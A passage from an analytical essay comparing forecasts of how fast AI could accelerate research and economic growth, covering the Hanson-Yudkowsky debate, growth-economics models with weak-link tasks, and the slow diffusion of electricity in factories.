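The 42-month figure accounts only for research effort. Suppose that 6 of the original 18 months go to building factories and running experiments, which no amount of thinking can shorten. With r at 1.14, successive doublings then take 18, 12.8, 9.9 and 8.2 months, approaching 6. Progress in chips becomes exponential again, about three times as fast as before. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents an explosion in this way, so it is much safer to predict that Moore's law would speed up than that it would explode.

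A lack of money could slow chip development further. Intel's spending on each generation of chips has grown exponentially, even after adjusting for inflation. To produce three generations in 18 months instead of one, it would have to at least triple its yearly investment. The rest of the economy would have to supply the money and materials, and it might not be growing any faster.

Experiments limit progress more in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky observes that astronomers and particle physicists already schedule every minute on their instruments, so thinking twice as fast might not speed up their work, while mathematicians need little except time to think. He infers that thought is usually scarcer than equipment, because most laboratories shut at night so that people can sleep. That seems right for now, but a laboratory that runs eight hours a day can only triple its use of the equipment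 before the equipment becomes the limit. Yudkowsky replies that investment would then move into faster instruments, and that a fast mind would get more out of existing data. He accepts that building new instruments takes longer than writing new software.

The example also assumes that denser chips are faster. Density kept doubling, but the speed at which a processor performs successive steps stopped following its old trend in 2004. Denser chips may therefore let more AI researchers work at once without making any of them think faster, and doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the pace of research. Suppose that doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. Based on the hiring record, each doubling would then take √(1.14/2), or about 0.75, times as long as the one before, and the total would rise from 42 months to about 73.

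At seventeen, Yudkowsky had started asking what happens "when computers are doing the research." By 2013 he no longer thought Moore's law would matter much. He expected an AI system to improve its own algorithms and spread onto existing computers, because waiting for a new generation of chips would be too slow. This would avoid most of the delay from factories, but make the record of past chip progress much less useful for forecasting. Algorithms have a different r, and finding it requires evidence from AI research.

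### Hanson's demand for tested abstractions

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which they argued about how suddenly AI would advance. Hanson objected to relying on untested abstractions. He wrote that it is "way too easy" to come up with new mechanisms and abstractions, so people should first try them on familiar cases, where there is plenty of data. For example, he thought a theory of how Einstein reached his insights should be tested on ordinary insights, because there have been so few Einsteins. He preferred the concepts of growth economics, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking against data and against each other.

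Yudkowsky replied that familiar data often fit several explanations equally well. Chip improvement may have depended on the passage of time, on growing investment with diminishing returns, or on how much thinking researchers did. These explanations lead to different predictions for a world with faster researchers. Simply extending the curve assumes the first explanation, which is no better tested for predicting such a world than the others.

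Yudkowsky then asked Hanson whether chips would have improved on the same dates if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. Hanson pointed to his economic model of machine intelligence, which treats labour as a single quantity combining the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky objected that the model left out minds faster than ours and took the falling price of computers as given. He asked what rule made Hanson's new assumptions acceptable and his own suspect. Hanson said that economists begin with the simplest standard version, but he agreed that it would be reasonable to treat the speed of researchers separately.

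Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule may therefore give no answer about the largest changes. But that doesn't make an untested answer reliable, and Yudkowsky's favourite example of a successful forecast supports Hanson. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi withdrew a control rod from the first nuclear reactor in stages. After each early stage, the neutron level rose and then flattened out. Before the last stage, Fermi announced that it would keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Someone extrapolating from the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. Fermi could predict the rise because physicists had already studied neutrons and uranium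 closely, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands minds nearly so well.

In the debate, Hanson also compared the argument for an explosion to a bad business plan, in which a company's founders try many models of demand, find explosive sales growth in some of them, and conclude that even a tiny chance of such growth justifies the investment. He argued that investors should be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. He added that feedback is common in economic history. For example, cheaper transport widens markets, wider markets allow more specialised firms, and some of those firms improve transport. Yudkowsky thought AI was different because the result of the work would change the mind doing the work. He compared this to reinvesting the regular payments from a bond instead of just collecting them.

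The chip estimate partly satisfies Hanson because it takes r from the hiring record of a familiar industry, so the conclusion no longer depends on choosing a convenient curve from an abstract set. But whether better chips would speed up research remains untested, because no past researcher ran on a chip.

### When the amount of thinking changed

Human brains may have stayed much the same, but people did more thinking with them as populations grew, more people learned to read, and writing, printing and computers let them build on each other's work. A critic can therefore say that the experiment Yudkowsky wants, increasing the amount of thinking, has already happened, with disappointing results. The world's output of scientific papers has been doubling about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky himself doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

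Yudkowsky answers that people could only add more brains, which he considers the least valuable kind of improvement. He expects larger returns from bigger or faster minds, and the largest from better-designed ones. He argues that no number of chimpanzees can replace one human engineer. He also cites a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team in which about five thousand people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the example much weaker.

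Adding scientists has brought poor returns, and how far this would hold for AI depends on the cause. If problems got harder as more people joined, extra AI researchers would face the same difficulty. If discoveries have to come one after another, copying AI researchers would achieve little, but speeding them up would achieve a lot. Yudkowsky suspects that human institutions dilute the average scientist's contribution about as fast as they add scientists. In that case, AI systems might do much better, because they could copy a skill directly instead of training each newcomer for years. These explanations are hard to separate using historical evidence, because every extra scientist was a person working in a human institution.

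Writing and printing are a harder case for Yudkowsky's argument. They changed the pace of progress without changing the brain, so a constant brain doesn't guarantee a constant trend. Perhaps most of the human advantage over chimpanzees came from learning to accumulate knowledge, a gain that a species can make only once. In that case, a better brain might add much less than the gap between chimpanzees and humans suggests. Yudkowsky replies that printing came long after writing and still seems to have brought great gains, so writing had not exhausted the benefits of better communication. He finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold. Printing supports his broader view that trends depend on how much thinking gets done and how well, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a new kind of mind.

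Computers come closest to the case he has in mind, because engineers have long used them to design their successors. By 2013 the largest chips in one of Intel's ranges had more than two billion transistors, too many to lay out by hand. In the debate, Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build better tools for building better tools. In 1968 his group showed the public the first mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools never made the group radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

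Yudkowsky thought that too little of Engelbart's output fed back into the minds doing the work. This matters because the work left to people limits how much computers can speed up research. If computers instantly do half of a research project, the project goes only twice as fast, because people still need as long as before for the other half. If computers do 90 percent, it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. Moore's law could therefore stay much the same through decades of computer-aided design and still be a poor guide to what would happen if machines did all the research. For the doublings to keep getting shorter without limit, the share of the work that needs a person has to fall to zero.

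## The case for keeping economic relations and changing the workforce

Growth economists use their existing equations to account for the work that still needs a person. They estimate from past data how workers, machines and ideas combine to produce output, assume that those relations will hold, and then model machines as supplying some or all of the labour. Because they treat AI systems as extra workers or equipment, they don't have to guess what a new kind of mind would do. Their forecasts still range from output doubling every two or three years to incomes in 2060 only slightly above the old trend, mostly because they disagree about how long some necessary tasks will need people.

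### How research effort turns into growth

Most of these models contain an ideas production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the stock of existing ideas. A common form is

dA/dt = δS^λA^φ

A is the stock of ideas, S is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ gives the return to extra effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make the next one easier, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first.

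Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = δS^λA^(φ−1)

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. The term S^λ then pushes g up at the rate λn. If φ is below 1, the growing stock of ideas pulls g down at the rate (1 − φ)g. The two cancel when

g = λn/(1 − φ)

If g is above this rate, the downward pull is stronger and g falls, and if g is below it, g rises, so growth settles at this rate wherever it starts. Hiring more researchers once raises growth only temporarily. Lasting growth requires research effort that keeps growing.

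A common estimate for the whole economy, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, comes from the same study by Bloom, Jones and colleagues as the hiring record for chips. With these values, ideas grow by 1 percent a year when research effort grows by 3 percent. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ), or eight, times as much research as the last, compared with about 1.14 times for chips. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because chip density doubled every two years, while productivity in American business takes nearly sixty years to double at its post-war rate.

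Now let machines do the research, so that S no longer depends on the number of people. If S rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

When λ + φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When it is lower, the growth rate fades as ideas accumulate. When it is higher, each new idea raises the growth rate, and A reaches infinity after 1/((λ + φ − 1)g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With λ + φ at 2 and initial growth of 1 percent, that takes 100 years. For λ = 1, the condition for an explosion is φ > 0, which is equivalent to r < 2 in the chip example. Chips easily meet this condition, but the whole economy, with φ at −2, is far from meeting it.

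### Output that buys more workers

An explosion in the whole economy therefore needs a second source of feedback. Tom Davidson described one in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in less than three years. He argued that for most of history, better technology raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. It starts again if AI systems can do people's work, because an economy can spend its extra output on more AI workers.

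Suppose machines do everything, so that output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI systems. Assume that people invest 20 percent of output, that 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, and that the stock is initially worth two and a half years of output. The stock then grows by 20/2.5 − 5, or 3 percent a year, even without new ideas. If A doubles, each machine produces twice as much and the stock grows by 11 percent a year. If A doubles again, the stock grows by 27 percent a year. Research effort grows along with output, so A continues to rise even with φ at −2, and each rise makes the stock grow faster. In these equations, growth starts at an ordinary rate but explodes for any value of φ.

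Reinvesting all output would raise the starting growth rate from 3 to 35 percent a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a forum post revised in May 2026, replaces this rough calculation with one based on data from 398 American industries. From the steel, electricity and machinery each industry uses, and the rate at which equipment wears out, it calculates the fastest growth that present production methods would allow if labour were free. This is the most cautious way to keep past relations, because the amount of iron ore in a tonne of steel hardly depends on who runs the mill. But full reinvestment would leave nothing to consume, so the result is an upper limit for those methods and not a forecast.

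Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020). They distinguished AI that produces goods, which lets capital "self-replicate", from AI that produces knowledge, which lets it "self-improve". They concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. An earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones also includes the production of both goods and knowledge. In that model, growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both, but tasks that resist automation can hold growth back.

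In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the objections and gave three reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's. First, doubling the machines and the AI workers would double output even without new ideas, and the larger economy would also produce more ideas, so output would more than double. Second, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks within a short period would itself cause a large jump in output.

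They then considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and slow automation. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they did not think anyone should be highly confident of it. They remained unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth, how valuable superhuman abilities would be, and how fast automation would happen.

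The equations give strong reason to think that an economy in which machines can do nearly everything would grow very fast. But they don't show when machines will reach that point, and until then, growth depends on the tasks that people still have to do.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from similar equations and forecast slow change. They divide production into many tasks, all of them essential. Some are weak links, which improve slowly and so limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, so output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. If σ were 1 or higher, an unlimited supply of one task would make output unlimited.

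The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 1/2. Call the amount of work that AI takes over X, the amount of all other work Z, and total output Y. Then

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b are constants. In a competitive market, the share of income paid for the first group of tasks, s, equals its share of the right-hand side, so a/X = s/Y and b/Z = (1 − s)/Y. Now suppose AI makes the first group free and unlimited. The term a/X falls to zero, while b/Z stays as it was. This leaves

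1/new output = (1 − s)/Y

so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). A research project speeds up by the same factor when computers instantly do a share s of it. For other values of σ below 1, the same steps give

new output/old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so if σ is 1/2, making all its present tasks free would raise output by about 2 percent. Doing the same for half the economy would double output. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their March 2026 draft, which makes the gains smaller.

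| Share of income whose tasks become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all pay) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.50 times | 3.38 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The second row is their rough estimate for automating all cognitive work. Labour receives about two-thirds of income, and they assume that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in all such work would raise output by only 19 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, and the boost would then end. Even with σ at 1/2, infinite productivity in half the economy would bring growth to Davidson's threshold only if the change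 took less than about 2.6 years.

The 2 percent for software covers only what software does now. If cheap programming let software take over bookkeeping or claims handling as well, s would be larger. The calculation also holds the amount of other work fixed, although people whose tasks were automated could take on more of it. Suppose half the workforce moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19, which is still far from an explosion. Jones and Tonetti's full simulations do let workers move.

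The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income paid to computers and related equipment has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour, with estimates between about 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because firms in the data could replace workers partly by automating new tasks, which σ doesn't include. The evidence that σ was below 1 for past technology is quite convincing, but it isn't precise enough to choose between the columns of the table.

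### Seventy years of automation

To find out how fast the weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti first measured what automation had contributed to past growth. In their framework, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs less than a worker. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so switching gains nothing by itself. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better at the task, while a person would hardly have improved. This gives

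productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.2 percent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline, which combines human improvement with all other sources of growth, contributed about zero, or perhaps slightly less. Capital received 35 percent of income, and machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. So almost all of the growth came from giving more tasks to machines that kept improving. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87 percent lower.

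Because no statistical office records how many tasks firms have automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool listed essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at various dates. The estimated average level of automation in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. At that rate, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people were still doing each year.

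Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and their January 2026 draft described it as the key weak link in their results. Their checks support this. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage in private business could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. They also assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people keep. They justify this by Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it across the economy.

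### Slow and fast futures from the same equations

Jones and Tonetti added an ideas production function for their forecasts, setting λ to 1 and φ to −2. Firms spend a fixed share of output on research, so automating the production of goods also makes research cheaper. New ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines then take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending.

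They ran this model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, AI continues the past trend, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points faster than people. Jones calls this second case "Moore's Law everywhere" in the slides for a May 2026 talk, which give newer results than the March draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, reports that a later version of the paper sets σ at 0.2. The forecasts changed between versions as follows.

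| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues the past: income per person above old trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| AI continues the past: income per person above old trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| All machines improve like computers: growth in 2040 | not modelled | 9.6% a year | 13.0% a year |
| All machines improve like computers: income per person in 2040 relative to old trend | not modelled | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

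In the May results of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth under the first assumption rises from 2.0 percent to 2.3 percent in 2040, 2.6 percent in 2060 and 3.0 percent in 2080. The 2040 forecast hardly changed between versions, even though σ fell from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March, probably because the other numbers were refitted to the same seventy years of history each time. The rate at which machines improve affected the forecast much more than any revision did.

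The revisions did change what happens in the very long run. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number Φ. If total spending on research grows by 1 percent, the ideas it pays for eventually raise income per person by Φ percent. When Φ is below 1, growth in income per person settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is now population growth. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti had Φ at 1.40 and estimated that income would become infinite after 178 years. In March, Φ for the continuation of the past was 0.95. With population growing at 1 percent a year, that puts long-run growth at 19 percent a year, with no explosion.

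So a modest change to σ turned an eventual explosion into very fast steady growth. Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would bring the explosion back, since Φ would become about 1.02. No economist can estimate φ that precisely. But over the next few decades, it matters little whether Φ is above or below 1, because growth under the first assumption approaches its long-run rate extremely slowly. With computer-like improvement, Φ is about 2.06, and in the March draft income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

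The paper models three versions of the far future. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI continues past trends, all three versions give almost identical growth for the next 75 years. We therefore can't use seventy years of data on the first four-fifths of tasks to predict how the last fifth will go, just as we can't use records of human minds to predict how another kind of mind would perform.

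Jones thinks it distinctly possible that AI will accelerate growth, but he expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, emphasizes the delay more. It reports Jones's calculation that replacing half of all inputs would raise output by 19 percent, which matches a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, the same change would double output.

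### Which parameters AI could change

The critics apply the Lucas critique to these models. Jones and Tonetti took σ, φ and the pace of automation from an economy in which people did whatever machines could not, and AI might change all three. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that an economist ten years ago would have recognised its parts. He thinks averaging over several decades hides important information from the last three to five years.

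He suggests, for example, that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them choose what to try. The first suggestion is reasonable as far as φ reflects human limits. Scientists take longer to reach the frontier of a field as knowledge grows, and an AI system may not have that problem. But φ also reflects how many easy discoveries are left, which AI can't change. The argument about λ is weaker, because Jones and Tonetti already set λ at 1, so that doubling research effort doubles the flow of new ideas. Better choices of experiment would more naturally raise δ, the number of ideas from a given amount of effort. A one-off rise in δ would speed up progress for a time without changing Φ.

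Coey also argues that firms would direct research at the tasks that hold back output, whereas in the model every idea improves machines by the same proportion at all tasks. Tasks that hold back output do command high prices, so firms have a strong reason to work on them. But firms had the same reason between 1950 and 2023, and the measured automation rate already includes the effect of their efforts. His point matters for the future only if AI makes it much easier to aim research at a chosen task.

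Another of his proposals is to add digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. In the equations, a digital worker is a machine that can do more tasks, so this is a disagreement about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. He also suggests that people and AI may do some tasks together. That would raise the rate at which people are assumed to improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year by introspection. If some tasks always need people, this rate determines long-run growth, so steady improvement by nurses or teachers using AI tools would matter a great deal.

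Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the timing. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast case, and thinks the whole disagreement is about when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The main evidence is that AI systems can complete rapidly longer tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR, and that other tests show similar trends. Most of these tests involve work on a computer, and the blogger simply claims that the pattern extends to physical work. The post does cite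 robotics research on dexterity, but robots that do well in a laboratory are still some way from being able to rewire an old house.

The post also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, where investment can supply everything else in unlimited amounts, but in an economy short of energy, land or minerals, σ still determines how far those shortages hold back output. Bayesian Investor expects energy limits after 2030, and Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land. The model's explosive cases leave out both limits, which would remain even if machines did all the work.

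Of these numbers, σ seems the least likely to change. It describes how far more of one task can make up for less of another, and a house needs both wiring and a roof whether people or robots build it. In the long run, firms might redesign products to avoid a scarce task, which would raise σ somewhat. The exponent φ could change moderately. The pace of automation and the rate at which machines improve are much more likely to change, because they depend directly on what machines can do. The pace of automation already differs widely between industries in the sample. Machines took over 1.6 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in retail, but 4.2 percent in computer manufacturing.

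This also gives a way to measure how far apart the two sides are. At 1.7 percent a year, the tasks left to people would halve in about forty years, and at 4 percent in about seventeen. For people's share of tasks to fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in 2030, the rate would need to average about 40 percent a year, more than twenty times its post-war level. Bayesian Investor's forecast requires something close to that, at least for the tasks that growth depends on. Carefully counting tasks every year or two, in building and nursing as well as in software, would show fairly soon whether the rate was rising towards 40 percent or staying near 2 percent.

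## The case that institutions will set the pace, as with earlier technologies

Even when a machine can do a task, a firm may not hand it over, because managers have to trust the machine, reorganise work around it and sometimes get a regulator's permission. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the systems improve. By "normal" they mean that people will take up AI much as they took up electricity and the internet, though they expect the eventual effects to be very large. Their forecast assumes that people and organisations will continue to change slowly, as they have in the past.

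### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, the development of products that use them. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and gives each stage its own measure and obstacles.

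| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Standard tests, known as benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Systems are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
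| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, a good product three more, and the reorganisation of an industry another twenty. If AI systems did all the research and cut the first two years to nothing, the industry would finish changing after 23 years instead of 25. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say their forecast would hold even if research on AI methods sped up without limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they add that readers should not judge their view by a disappointing new model or a breakthrough.

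This reasoning assumes that better methods don't also shorten the later stages, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they sometimes do. Large language models made it almost trivial to build a translation program, and the game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in hours from little more than the rules. Developers of self-driving cars also relied on repeated practice, in which better cars drove in harder conditions and collected better data. But they needed over two decades, because the cars practiced on real roads and developers had to limit that practice for safety.

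The pair expect the same slowness wherever mistakes could cause serious harm. They compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complex systems can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. Hospitals had good reason to be slow to adopt a tool like that, but it is harder to infer how slowly they would adopt one that worked.

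### Factories and the electric motor

The main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers were spreading while productivity grew slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Factories were similarly slow to change.

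| Year | Electricity in American factories |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Thomas Edison begins selling electric power |
| 1883 | A factory probably uses it to drive machinery for the first time |
| 1889 | Electric motors make up about 0.3 percent of the capacity for driving machines |
| 1899 | Less than 5 percent |
| 1919 | Just over 50 percent |
| 1929 | Nearly 80 percent |

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories powered their machines before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not this suited the order of the work.

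At first, factory owners who electrified replaced only the engine. In 1895 a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts. They could also arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the rest.

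The effect on productivity was late but large. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work in manufacturing rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and 72 percent in the following decade. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that output relative to both labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

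David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–1917, when large power stations and regional networks had replaced many factories' own generators. Many owners also had steam-powered factories that still worked well, so it did not pay to scrap them for a better layout. Most new layouts came only in the 1920s, when firms were investing heavily in new plants.

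But other conditions changed besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour better. David estimates that the growth of electric motor capacity accounts for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing. The forty-year lag therefore depended partly on American events that had little to do with electricity. Although the lag is good evidence that reorganisation takes time, its length is a poor basis for predicting how long AI will take.

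Even this surge did not permanently change the pace of American growth. Charles Jones, whose weak-link model predicts slow change from AI, observes that income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 percent a year through electricity, computers and the internet. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises about sevenfold in a century. Someone forecasting from the record of these technologies would expect growth to stay near 2 percent with AI.

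However, steady growth doesn't mean that the new technologies contributed little. Older sources of growth may have been running out, in which case growth would have slowed without electricity and computers. We can't determine from the record how much each technology added, because nobody can observe the same economy without it. The record also contains no case in which a technology took over most of the thinking.

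### Whether AI workers would need as long

When factories switched to electric motors, engineers and managers had to work out new layouts, and workers had to learn new jobs. If AI systems could do the work of engineers and managers, they could do much of this learning and reorganising themselves. A firm might also give an AI worker the same documents and instructions it gives a new employee, and so benefit without reorganising first. Once one system had learned a job, its developer could copy the skill to all the others. Critics can therefore accept David's findings about electrification and still reject the forecast that AI will take decades.

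The history shows which delays this argument would remove.

| Delay in electrification | Nearest equivalent for AI | Could AI workers shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and managers had to learn new designs | People have to learn what to give AI and how to check it | Yes, if AI can do most of the learning and checking |
| Old factories still worked | Firms still use old software, records and routines | Partly, because new firms can start without them |
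| Cheap power needed large stations and networks | AI needs chips, data centres and electricity | Partly, because construction takes time even with perfect plans |
| Local regulation held back large utilities | Professions and products need licences and approval | Only as far as people change the rules |

The second delay could be worse for AI than it was for electricity. David noted that a firm's information systems, unlike its buildings, don't wear out, so the firm may never have to replace them. But new firms have no old systems to protect, and if they could use AI workers to take customers from established firms, an industry might change much faster than any one firm in it.

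Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations depend on a great deal of unwritten knowledge. AI systems would have to acquire it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, while privacy rules would limit what they could pass on. This seems right about systems that learn mainly from text. But new employees also arrive without a firm's unwritten knowledge, and most become useful within months. If AI systems learned on the job as well as people do, unwritten knowledge would explain a delay of months in each firm, much less than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

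Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for obstacles outside the firm. Testing drugs and economic policies requires experiments on people, which societies limit because they can do harm. Their later guide notes that air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks. Better software alone would not remove such obstacles, because governments and other bodies have to agree on a change. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation or some other outside constraint still holds up the rest.

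They also recommend some of the slowness they predict. They describe their thesis as both a prediction and a prescription, and they want people to stay in control of AI. In the future they envision, more and more jobs consist of directing and supervising AI systems. If people had to check all of the systems' work, the speed at which people read and decide would limit the whole economy.

But Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every AI decision would usually either make the approval a formality or let a less careful competitor win. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, as in other industries where accidents are dangerous, and these take far less human time. The better these methods work, the less reason there is to expect AI to spread at a human pace, so the essay's proposals weaken its forecast.

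The two also limit how far ahead they forecast. They do not claim that progress will stop at the world they describe, and they think predicting what comes after it would be as futile as predicting computers at the start of the industrial revolution. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Their case is therefore mainly about a long transition in which people still run things, and it gives much less guidance about an economy that people no longer run.

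### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, agree that institutions are slow but expect technology to advance regardless. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI would probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Each year, they think, developers could run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability as the year before, because each system would need about a tenth of the computing power and developers would have 2.5 times as much of it.

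If AI systems came to contribute as much research as people do, and both trends then continued for another year, total research effort would become 13 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this estimate cautious because it includes only the gain from additional systems and leaves out any gain from smarter ones.

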